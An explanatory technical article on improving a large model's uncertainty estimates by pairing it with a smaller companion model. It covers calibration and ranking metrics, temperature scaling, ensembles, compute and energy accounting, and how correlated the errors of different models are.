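# Using a smaller model to improve a larger model's uncertainty estimates: methods, compute cost and evidence

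## What uncertainty estimates are, how they are scored and how they are usually improved

An uncertainty estimate is a number that indicates how likely a machine-learning model's answer is to be wrong. A hospital can use it to pass doubtful scans to a doctor, and a company can use it to decide when its chatbot should decline to answer. Large neural networks produce these estimates as a by-product of answering, but the estimates are often poor, most commonly because they understate the chance of error. One standard remedy is to run several large models and average their outputs, which multiplies the computation required. A proposal that requires less computation is to run a single large model, called the base model, alongside a much smaller one, called the companion model.

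### From logits to confidence

Take a model that must choose among K options. These might be the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or the four answers to a multiple-choice question. The model's last layer outputs one raw score per option, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

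$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model's answer is the option with the largest logit, and its confidence is the probability of that option. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) defines uncertainty as one minus this confidence. It also tests entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over all the options, and finds no meaningful difference between the two measures.

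The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two options there is a single gap, Δ, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A gap of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Separately, a model ranks its answers well if it gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, whatever the exact numbers.

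*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates the difference between calibration and the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. It uses two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 5% of predictions that are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor could therefore avoid all its wrong predictions by acting only on those with a confidence of 0.6, even though the model is badly calibrated.

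Whether calibration or ranking matters more depends on how the estimates are used. Calculating the expected loss from an error requires calibrated probabilities, because the probability is multiplied by the size of the loss. Selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, depends mostly on ranking, because the operator can adjust the threshold to compensate for miscalibration.

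### Ten predictions, scored

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions and gets seven right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. The discussion of temperature scaling below uses the last column.

| Question | Confidence | Answer | Confidence at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.97 | right | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.81 |
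| 5 | 0.93 | right | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.69 | wrong | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.64 | right | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.56 | wrong | 0.53 |

The average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the model is overconfident.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct option, reverses its sign, and averages the result over all questions. Question 1 contributes −ln 0.99, or 0.01. On question 4 the model gave the correct option a probability of only 0.05, which contributes −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The average over the ten questions is 0.60, and question 4 accounts for half of the total.

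The Brier score is less sensitive to a single confident mistake. For each option, it takes the squared difference between the probability and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds these up over the options, so scores run from 0 to 2 and the ten answers score 0.38. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) divides by the number of options, which would make the score 0.19. Brier scores from different papers are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same convention. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Both also improve when the model's accuracy improves, so neither measures calibration alone.

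Expected calibration error (ECE) does aim at calibration alone. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the n answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

With four equal bins between 0 and 1, only the upper two contain any answers, because the option chosen from two always has a probability of at least 0.5. Seven answers have a confidence above 0.75, with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.86. The other three have an average confidence of 0.63 and an accuracy of 0.33. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.13.

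AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer to question 4 has lower confidence than three of the right answers, the one to question 8 has lower confidence than six, and the one to question 10 has lower confidence than all seven. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. A random order would give 0.5 on average.

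In selective prediction, the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In this example, risk is zero up to 30% coverage. It rises to 25% at 40% coverage, when question 4 is included, then falls to 14% at 70% and ends at 30% when the model answers everything. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverage levels, and lower is better. AURC is 0.15 here, and would have been 0.065 if the model had been least confident in its three wrong answers.

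An operator with a fixed accuracy standard may prefer SAC@98 (selective accuracy constraint), which Zhou and colleagues use for demanding applications. It is the largest coverage at which accuracy stays at 98% or above. For the ten questions it is 30%. A perfect ranking would have given 70%, so one confident mistake in fourth place removes more than half of the usable coverage.

A model can improve its AURC or SAC@98 by getting more answers right, without getting better at identifying which ones are wrong. AUROC is less affected by this, but it can still be affected when a method changes the answers as well as the confidences. A model with good overall accuracy can also be poor at selecting which answers to keep. Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that one, EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage. A less accurate model, ViT-B/32-SAM,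 exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%, even though its AURC was worse.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the fix for overconfidence that takes the least compute. It divides every logit by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them less even. Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples that the model did not train on. The temperature setting that makes a chatbot's text more or less random is the same operation, except that the user sets T by hand.

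With two options, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.95, for example, means odds of 19 to 1, which become 4.36 to 1, or a confidence of 0.81. The last column of the table shows the results for all ten answers. (Their NLL is lowest at a temperature of about 1.9, but 2 makes the arithmetic easier.) Average confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.73, close to the accuracy of 0.70. NLL drops from 0.60 to 0.53, the Brier score from 0.38 to 0.36, and ECE from 0.13 to 0.03. The drop in ECE is somewhat doubtful because it depends on using four bins. With ten bins, which ten answers are far too few to fill, ECE would rise from 0.21 to 0.22.

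AUROC, AURC and SAC@98 do not change. The confidence is now $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$, which rises with Δ whatever T is, so the ten questions stay in the same order. The answer to question 4 is still wrong and still ranks above four correct answers.

Temperature scaling can greatly improve the calibration of real networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern networks were much more overconfident than older, smaller ones, and it brought temperature scaling into wide use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling cut a 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and finding the temperature takes a fraction of a second. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible correction that fits a full table of weights over the classes, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the few examples available.

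Temperature scaling remains the most popular way to correct a model's confidence, according to Mattei and Loureiro (2026) in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. They prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the model's answers, and that fitting it is a convex problem in one variable, which an optimiser solves easily. But if the model makes no mistakes on the fitting examples, the fit pushes the temperature T towards zero, which pushes the model's confidence towards 100%. Language models also need the correction, because Mattei and Loureiro note that they tend to be fairly well calibrated after their initial training but that later reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning make their calibration worse.

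Because scaling is fitted by minimising NLL, it can occasionally make ECE worse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label images pixel by pixel, scaling raised one method's ECE from 0.035 to 0.043, while the AUROC of its uncertainty stayed at 0.722.

With more than two options, changing the temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Confidence then depends on the gap between the top option and each rival, and temperature does not affect all the gaps equally. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a three-class example with two inputs, whose logits are (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). Their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at temperature 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at temperature 3, so their order reverses. The higher temperature raises the probability of both rivals for the first input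 but only of the distant rival for the second, so the first input loses more confidence.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps need finely tuned logits and affect very few inputs. On CIFAR-100, they found that temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left selective performance largely unchanged. On ImageNet, however, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised AUROC for most of the 523 models, often by a clear margin. ImageNet has ten times as many classes, which leaves more room for reordering and may explain part of the difference. Most of the models that improved had a fitted temperature below 1. When the temperature was above 1, as it is for an overconfident model, AUROC tended to fall.

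*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) instead chooses the temperature to minimise AURC directly. However, a single temperature applied to every input still uses only the logits that the model already produced. More elaborate calibration methods do not necessarily rank answers better. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a form of histogram binning gave the best calibration overall but lowered AUROC in most cases, because it replaces each confidence with the average accuracy of its bin and so ties all answers in that bin.

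To move question 4 down the list, a method has to treat it differently from question 5, which the model answered correctly with nearly the same confidence. No choice of temperature can do this when each question has two options. The method needs information about the individual question beyond the model's own logits.

### Deep ensembles

One way to improve uncertainty estimates is to use more than one model. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, usually with the same design. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues start each network from different random weights and train it on the same data in a different random order. They recommend five networks by default and average the networks' probabilities. Zhou and colleagues, among others, average the logits instead.

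Suppose a second network gives the same answers as the first, with the same confidence, on nine of the ten questions, but gives the wrong answer on question 4 a probability of 0.30. The average for that answer is (0.95 + 0.30)/2, or about 0.63, which moves it from fourth to ninth in the confidence ranking. AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95 and SAC@98 from 30% to 60%. This example overstates the likely gain, since a real second network would also give lower probabilities to some right answers. Averaging improves the ranking only if the networks disagree more often where the first one is wrong.

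Ensemble members therefore need to be good individually and to make different mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The upper bound on a forest's error depends on the strength of its trees and the correlation between them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried to add variety by training each network on a random resample of the data, but this made performance worse because each network saw only about 63% of the distinct examples. Random starting weights and data shuffling provided enough variety without resampling. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, ensembles of five models improved selective performance more than the other methods compared.

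An ensemble of m members takes m times as much compute as a single member, because each one needs its own training run and has to process every new input. Even the smallest ensemble, with two members, doubles the compute, which may rule out ensembles for a model that already strains the available hardware.

Current practice also weakens the benefit. Few people train a large model from scratch. Most download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, or train it further on their own task. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) points out that providers usually release only one copy because pre-training is so expensive. Networks fine-tuned from the same copy tend to make similar mistakes because they tend to end up in the same basin, a region of similar weight settings where a straight line from one network to another doesn't pass through a bad one.

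Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, compared ensembles of five image classifiers that shared one pre-trained starting point with ensembles whose members had separately pre-trained starting points. On CIFAR-100, ensembles with a shared starting point were 85.7% accurate, against 86.8% for those with separate ones. On SUN-397, a set of scene photographs, the figures were 62.2% and 64.7%.

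Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned ensemble members lack the diversity for meaningful improvements, citing *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020). But in that paper, over 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each, ensembles whose members came from one pre-trained network and differed only in random seed averaged 74.9% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for a single fine-tuned network. Ensembles with varied pre-training averaged 76.8%, so sharing a starting point reduced the gain by about a third in that setting. However, these ensembles had up to 15 networks, and both studies' figures are for accuracy, which doesn't directly measure the quality of uncertainty estimates.

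Adding a second large model can improve calibration less than temperature scaling does, even though it doubles the inference compute. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case for Qwen2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, fine-tuned on ARC-C, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The single model had an ECE of 13.1%. An ensemble of two such models lowered this to 10.1%, while temperature scaling on the single model lowered it to 4.4% with almost no extra compute. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because its averaged output apparently wasn't temperature-scaled and ECE doesn't measure ranking, where an ensemble has more to offer.

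A small model that someone else pre-trained separately would avoid both difficulties, because it adds only a fraction of the compute and does not share the large model's starting point. But it is also less accurate, sometimes by a wide margin, and an average that gives it equal weight could make the answers worse. Zhou and colleagues propose fitting two weights, one for each model's logits, in place of a single temperature, and report gains for 10–20% more computation. The question is whether a small model that is wrong more often than the base model can take the place of a second large one.

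## How the extra compute is counted

The 10–20% that Zhou and colleagues quote is a ratio of FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are the additions and multiplications a model performs to process an input. They call this ratio the FLOPs balance:

$$\text{FLOPs balance} = \frac{\text{FLOPs(companion)}}{\text{FLOPs(base)}}$$

The balance is the fractional increase in compute from adding the companion. A base model alone has a balance of 0, an ensemble of two equally large models has a balance of 1, and an ensemble of five has a balance of 4. Some papers give the total compute instead of the increase. For example, Akturk and colleagues report that one of their pairs of language models uses about 1.22 times the base model's FLOPs, a balance of about 0.22.

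One of Zhou and colleagues' examples pairs two image classifiers. The larger, ConvNeXt-Base, has 89 million parameters and uses 15 billion FLOPs per image. The smaller, a RegNet, has 9 million parameters and uses 1.6 billion FLOPs per image. Running both takes about 11% more compute (1.6/15) than running ConvNeXt-Base alone.

### Counting operations

FLOPs figures usually come from a profiler, a program that calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the input and each layer. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Researchers disagree about whether to count this step, called a multiply-accumulate, as one operation or two. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) gives the example of an inner product, which multiplies two lists of n numbers item by item and adds up the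 results. This takes 2n − 1 operations if additions count separately, but some authors count n.

Akturk and colleagues count each multiply-accumulate as two FLOPs, as does *SweetSpot* (2026), which models the energy use of language models. The survey *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022) gives one FLOP per multiply-accumulate as the general definition. Papers do not always state their convention, but readers can sometimes work it out. For example, in *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues list an image classifier called ViT-B/16 at 17.6 billion FLOPs. It has 86.6 million parameters and processes each image as 197 inputs, made up of 196 pieces of the image and one extra input. If each parameter takes part in one multiply-accumulate per input, the total is about 17 billion, so they must have counted each multiply-accumulate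 as one FLOP.

The choice doesn't affect the FLOPs balance as long as both models' figures follow the same convention. If they don't, the balance is wrong by a factor of two. In the image example, the 11% would become 5% if only the base model's figure were doubled, or 21% if only the companion's were.

### Reading and writing text

A language model uses about 2 FLOPs per parameter to process one token (a word or part of a word), because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 14 billion FLOPs per token, whether it is reading or writing the token.

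The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more work as the text grows. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a common design at this size, it adds less than 3% to the count at 700 tokens but doubles it at about 27,000. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It overstates the work if many of the parameters are in the table that converts tokens into numbers, since looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic.

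Suppose a 7-billion-parameter base model processes a 200-token prompt and generates a 500-token answer. Those 700 tokens take 9.8 trillion FLOPs. The table shows how much compute some additional checks would use. The companion has 0.5 billion parameters, and each model processes the prompt only once, however many answers it generates.

| Extra work | Extra FLOPs | Increase in FLOPs | Increase in time on an otherwise idle GPU |
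|---|---|---|---|
| Companion reads the prompt and answer once | 0.7 trillion | 7% | 0.1% |
| Companion writes one answer of its own | 0.7 trillion | 7% | 7% |
| Companion writes ten answers | 5.2 trillion | 53% | 7% |
| Base model writes ten more answers | 70 trillion | 714% | 100% |

The first two rows have the same FLOPs, but writing takes about 70 times as long as reading. When a model reads existing text, the GPU (the chip that runs it) processes all the tokens together in a single pass, called prefill, and uses each weight it loads from memory for all 700 tokens. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU has to load all the weights again for every token. Its arithmetic units are mostly idle because they are waiting for weights to arrive, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

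Prefill time is therefore roughly the number of FLOPs divided by the GPU's arithmetic speed, and writing time is roughly the number of bytes loaded divided by its memory speed. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) uses similar formulas. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary GPU that performs 100 trillion FLOPs per second and loads 1,000 gigabytes per second, with two bytes per weight. The base model takes 14 milliseconds per token, or 7 seconds for its answer. The companion reads the prompt and answer in 7 milliseconds but takes half a second to write an answer. It can write ten answers in parallel in about the same time, because each load of the weights is used for all ten.

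These times are idealised and depend on the GPU having nothing else to do. A busy server handles many users' requests at once, which leaves less idle capacity for a companion. Fernandez, Na and colleagues measured a related effect in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025). They tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them in one pass. It reduced energy use by up to 29% when the GPU handled 16 or fewer requests at a time, but increased it by 26% at 128 requests, when the GPU had less capacity to spare for the extra arithmetic.

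When the task is to choose among fixed options, as in a multiple-choice test, both models mostly process input rather than write long answers, so comparing their FLOPs gives a better estimate of the extra time. The estimate can still be too low for short inputs. Fernandez and colleagues found that with short texts and few requests, prefill used the same energy regardless of text length, because the GPU was far from fully used. A small companion model may then save less than expected from its FLOPs.

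### Measured speed and energy

Zhou and colleagues checked their FLOPs figures against throughput, the number of images processed per second, on a single V100, an older data-centre GPU. They fitted a straight line between the two measures. For single models, R² was 0.938, meaning the line accounted for about 94% of the variation. For Duos, their name for a base model and companion whose logits are combined, R² was 0.795. They conclude that small increases in FLOPs translate directly into small increases in running time. The check supports this as a general tendency, but leaves about a fifth of the variation among Duos unexplained. A high R² shows that the points lie close to a line, but not that 10% more FLOPs means 10% more time.

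Dehghani and colleagues found that FLOPs, parameter count and speed are mostly consistent within one family of models but can be inconsistent between families. At similar FLOPs, EfficientNet classifiers were slower than RegNet and Swin classifiers, as expected, since EfficientNet's designers had optimised it for low FLOPs. Companions often come from a different family than the base model, so comparisons between the two can have the same problem.

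Even within a model family, a small model can take more time than its FLOPs suggest. Dehghani and colleagues timed versions of ViT-Base that split images into pieces of different sizes. ViT-B/64 uses 5% of the FLOPs of ViT-B/16 but takes 8% of the time (0.11 milliseconds per image against 1.30). It also has slightly more parameters, so parameter count would be an even worse guide to running time.

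*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that writing accounts for nearly all the energy used in running a language model, and that energy rises linearly with the number of tokens written. Studies differ on how much power the GPU draws at each stage. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes writing as drawing less power than prefill, the stage where the model reads its input. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), which tested small devices, found that average power stayed constant across inputs, but that writing took about ten times as long per token as reading. Fernandez and colleagues also found that writing used more energy per token. A companion model that only reads therefore saves energy as well as time.

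FLOPs don't reliably predict energy use. Fernandez and colleagues used FLOPs from a profiler to calculate how much energy three real workloads would need if the GPU ran at its full rated speed. Measured energy was 27–64% higher than this with vLLM, software built to run language models efficiently, and 103–507% higher with unoptimised PyTorch, a general-purpose library. On one of the chat workloads, PyTorch used 3.7 times as much energy as vLLM, so the choice of software could considerably change how much energy a companion uses. If the same gap applied to a companion with a balance of 7%, running it in PyTorch beside a base model in vLLM would add about 26% to the energy.

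The model's design also affects energy use. Fernandez and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model used up to 54% more energy than an ordinary model with about as many active parameters. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer code, found that FLOPs correlated with energy use when the models looked for security flaws but not when they looked for duplicated code.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 86 models on seven benchmarks. Ranking the models by the number of tokens they generated put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use, and ranking by active parameters was less accurate. Two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. Parameter counts probably predict energy use poorly in part because models generate answers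 of very different lengths, which matters less when a companion processes a fixed text. The energy ranking of models was almost identical on four hardware platforms. A measurement on one machine is therefore likely to show which of two companions uses less energy on another, although the amounts can differ severalfold.

### Memory, waiting time and one-off costs

The companion's weights also take up memory, which Akturk and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter base model needs 14 gigabytes and a 1.5-billion-parameter companion needs another 3. On a 24-gigabyte GPU, the base model alone would leave 10 gigabytes for the working data of users' requests, and the companion would take almost a third of that. The server could then handle fewer requests at once, which would raise the cost of each one. The FLOPs balance does not include this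 effect.

How long a user waits depends on whether the models run in parallel or in turn. If a classifier and its companion run at the same time on separate hardware, the wait is as long as the slower one takes, so a small companion may add almost no delay. If they share a GPU and run in turn, the wait is the sum of their times. A companion that checks a written answer can't finish until the base model has finished, though the check is quick if the companion only reads the answer and doesn't generate text.

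In both Duo studies, the companion also needs its own fine-tuning for most tasks before it can make predictions. Akturk and colleagues report 30–40 minutes to fine-tune and test a 7-billion-parameter base model on most of their datasets, using one A100 GPU, and a smaller companion should take less time. Zhou and colleagues also searched for good training settings for each model, which multiplies the number of runs. This initial compute matters little for a system that answers millions of questions, but it could exceed the compute needed to answer a few thousand.

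The two fusion weights, which set how much each model's logits count, take only seconds to fit once both models' outputs are available. Fitting them requires labelled examples, which can be expensive if only a doctor or lawyer can label them. Akturk and colleagues refitted the weights on random fifths of their validation sets and found that NLL on the test questions rose by at most 0.011 on five of six datasets. Results varied more on the remaining dataset, where a fifth of the validation set was only about 60 examples. They conclude that a few hundred labels are enough. An operator who already uses temperature scaling can fit the fusion weights on the same labelled set.

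### What "negligible" is relative to

Whether a paper can call a method's extra compute negligible depends on the baseline. In the worked example, having the companion write ten answers adds 53% to the FLOPs of the base model's single answer, but takes only 7% of the FLOPs of ten more answers from the base model. The 53% figure is the relevant one for an operator who currently runs the base model once per question. The 7% figure matters only to someone who would otherwise have generated the ten extra answers with the base model.

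In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have a second model, the verifier, read the first model's answer, and they measure how unlikely the words are under the verifier's predictions. They use one such reading as the unit of compute and don't count producing the answer. Their own method takes 1 unit, and having the verifier write an answer of T tokens takes between 1 and T. That range is consistent with the difference between FLOPs and time, because writing takes about as many FLOPs as reading but up to T passes through the model instead of one.

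They call the compute for the reading negligible on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects. But in many of their pairs the verifier is the larger model, and in one a 7-billion-parameter verifier checks a 0.5-billion-parameter model. By the two-FLOPs rule, the verifier uses 14 times as many FLOPs per token read as the small model uses to process it, which is a FLOPs balance of 14. The reading takes little compute compared with having the larger model write every long answer, but an operator who had planned to run only the small model would use 15 times as many FLOPs.

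## Why a less accurate model can add information

A smaller model can improve a larger model's uncertainty estimates even if it is less accurate. How much it helps depends on its quality and on how often the two models make the same mistakes, as with the members of a deep ensemble.

### Two confidence signals

Suppose a base model has answered many questions and each answer has two scores. The first, $s_1$, is the base model's confidence. The second, $s_2$, measures how strongly the companion supports the answer. Among wrong answers, each score follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among right answers, the distributions have the same shape, but their means are $d_1$ and $d_2$, called the separations.

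The difference between the scores of a random right answer and a random wrong one is also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. A score with separation d therefore has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A base model with a separation of 1.5 has an AUROC of 0.856, and a companion with a separation of 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.714.

The correlation r between the two models' scores is assumed to be the same among right answers as among wrong answers. If r is high, the companion tends to be unusually confident in the same wrong answers as the base model.

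To find out what the companion adds, subtract the part of its score that the base model's score already predicts. The remainder, $s_2 - r s_1$, has no correlation with $s_1$. Its mean is 0 for wrong answers and $d_2 - r d_1$ for right ones, and its variance is $1 - r^2$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a new, independent signal with a separation of $(d_2 - r d_1)/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The best weighted sum of two independent signals has a squared separation equal to the sum of their squared separations, so the best combined separation D satisfies

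$$D^2 = d_1^2 + \frac{(d_2 - r d_1)^2}{1 - r^2} = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2 r d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2}$$

The companion's contribution is a square, so it can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when $d_2 = r d_1$. The table shows the AUROC for separations of 1.5 and 0.8 and compares it with the AUROC from adding a second model as good as the base model.

| Correlation r | Best weight on companion (base = 1) | AUROC with best weights | AUROC with equal weights | AUROC with a second model of separation 1.5 |
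|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 0.856 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| 0.7 | −0.27 | 0.862 | 0.811 | 0.875 |

An uncorrelated weak companion raises AUROC almost as much as an equally strong second model with a correlation of 0.53, so a small model with a different origin can help about as much as a second large model fine-tuned from the same starting point as the base model. With a correlation of 0.3, the weak companion improves the ranking if its score gets about a quarter of the weight of the base model's, but equal weights make the ranking worse than using the base model alone.

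Above a correlation of 0.53, the best weight for the companion's score is negative. The companion's score then mostly reflects how easy a question seems, which also affects the base model's confidence, so subtracting it removes some of the noise in that confidence. It would be risky to count on this gain because it depends on the two scores keeping the same relationship on new questions.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues derived the same relationship, apart from a scale factor, for pairs made up of people and image classifiers. They tested it on 4,800 noisy photographs in 16 categories, using five neural networks. The estimated correlation was between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks, but only about 0.4 for a person and a network. A person and a network could outperform two networks even when each network was more accurate than the person.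 However, AlexNet, an older and weaker network, did not always help a person more than a second person did.

If a base model had a separation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.7 with its companion, the companion would need a separation above 1.05, or an AUROC of about 0.77 on its own, to receive a positive weight. This is only a rough guide, because all five networks had learned from the same photographs, which probably raised their correlation. Steyvers and colleagues also measured the correlation between scores for individual labels, not between confidence in right and wrong answers.

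### Weighted logits as opinion pools

A Duo combines logits by a weighted sum, as does the best combination above. Adding the two models' logits with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and applying the softmax gives each option a probability proportional to $p_1^{w_1} p_2^{w_2}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' probabilities for that option. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines it as a weighted geometric mean of the forecasts, rescaled to add to one, and describes it as an average of the experts' log-odds. The more familiar linear pool averages the probabilities.

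The two pools can give very different results when one forecaster is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two forecasts, 0.001 and 0.5. With equal weights, the linear pool gives about 0.25 and the logarithmic pool about 0.03. A forecast of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it adds no evidence either way, but averaging it in still halves the other forecaster's log-odds. A Duo can avoid this halving because its weights don't have to add up to one.

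The right weights depend on how much evidence the models share. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that weights of ½ and ½ are exact when two reports repeat the same evidence, since adding their log-odds in full would count it twice. In the two-signal case, suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and both models' log-odds are calibrated. The best weights are then 1 and 1 when the correlation r is zero. For two equally good models, each weight is 1/(1 + r), which falls to ½ as r approaches 1. For the weaker companion with a correlation of 0.3, the best weights are 0.92 for the base model and 0.48 for the companion, so calibrating each model separately and adding their log-odds would give the companion about twice the influence it should have.

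Stacking, a standard method in machine learning, can find these weights without measuring r. It trains a small model on the outputs of other models, using labelled examples. If the small model is a logistic regression and the scores are normal as above, it finds the best weights given enough labels. Fitting a Duo's two fusion weights is a very simple case of stacking.

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a logistic regression of this kind to combine the judgments of neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models. Both had to distinguish the real abstract of a neuroscience study from a version with altered results. The neuroscientists were less accurate than the models, but adding a person improved every team of models. Adding a person to a single model also helped more than adding a second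 model. When the regression used each member's choice but not their confidence, teams with a person no longer had a reliable advantage.

Both studies use people as the partner that differs from the model, and a small neural network is probably more similar to a large one than a person is. Yáñez and colleagues also chose models that were only slightly better than the people, because a much better model may leave people with nothing to add. A companion far weaker than its base model could likewise have nothing to add.

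### How far models' errors overlap

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

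This measure matters for a companion because the combined confidence falls when the two models favour different wrong answers and rises when they favour the same one. On Helm, two models would visibly disagree on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong. But the measure doesn't include how often both models are wrong on the same question, so it can't replace r.

In some specialised areas the overlap is greater. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that no method of combining the answers without labels can recover that knowledge. Fitted weights do use labels, and could at least avoid weighting the weakest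 model as heavily as the best, as the majority vote does.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. The difference is probably overstated, partly because the human figures come from different questions. Also, two forecasters who both give an unforeseeable event a 50% chance will make the same error even if they share no misconception.

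More capable models tend to give more similar answers, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this with CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, minus the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, with the result divided by the largest possible excess. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

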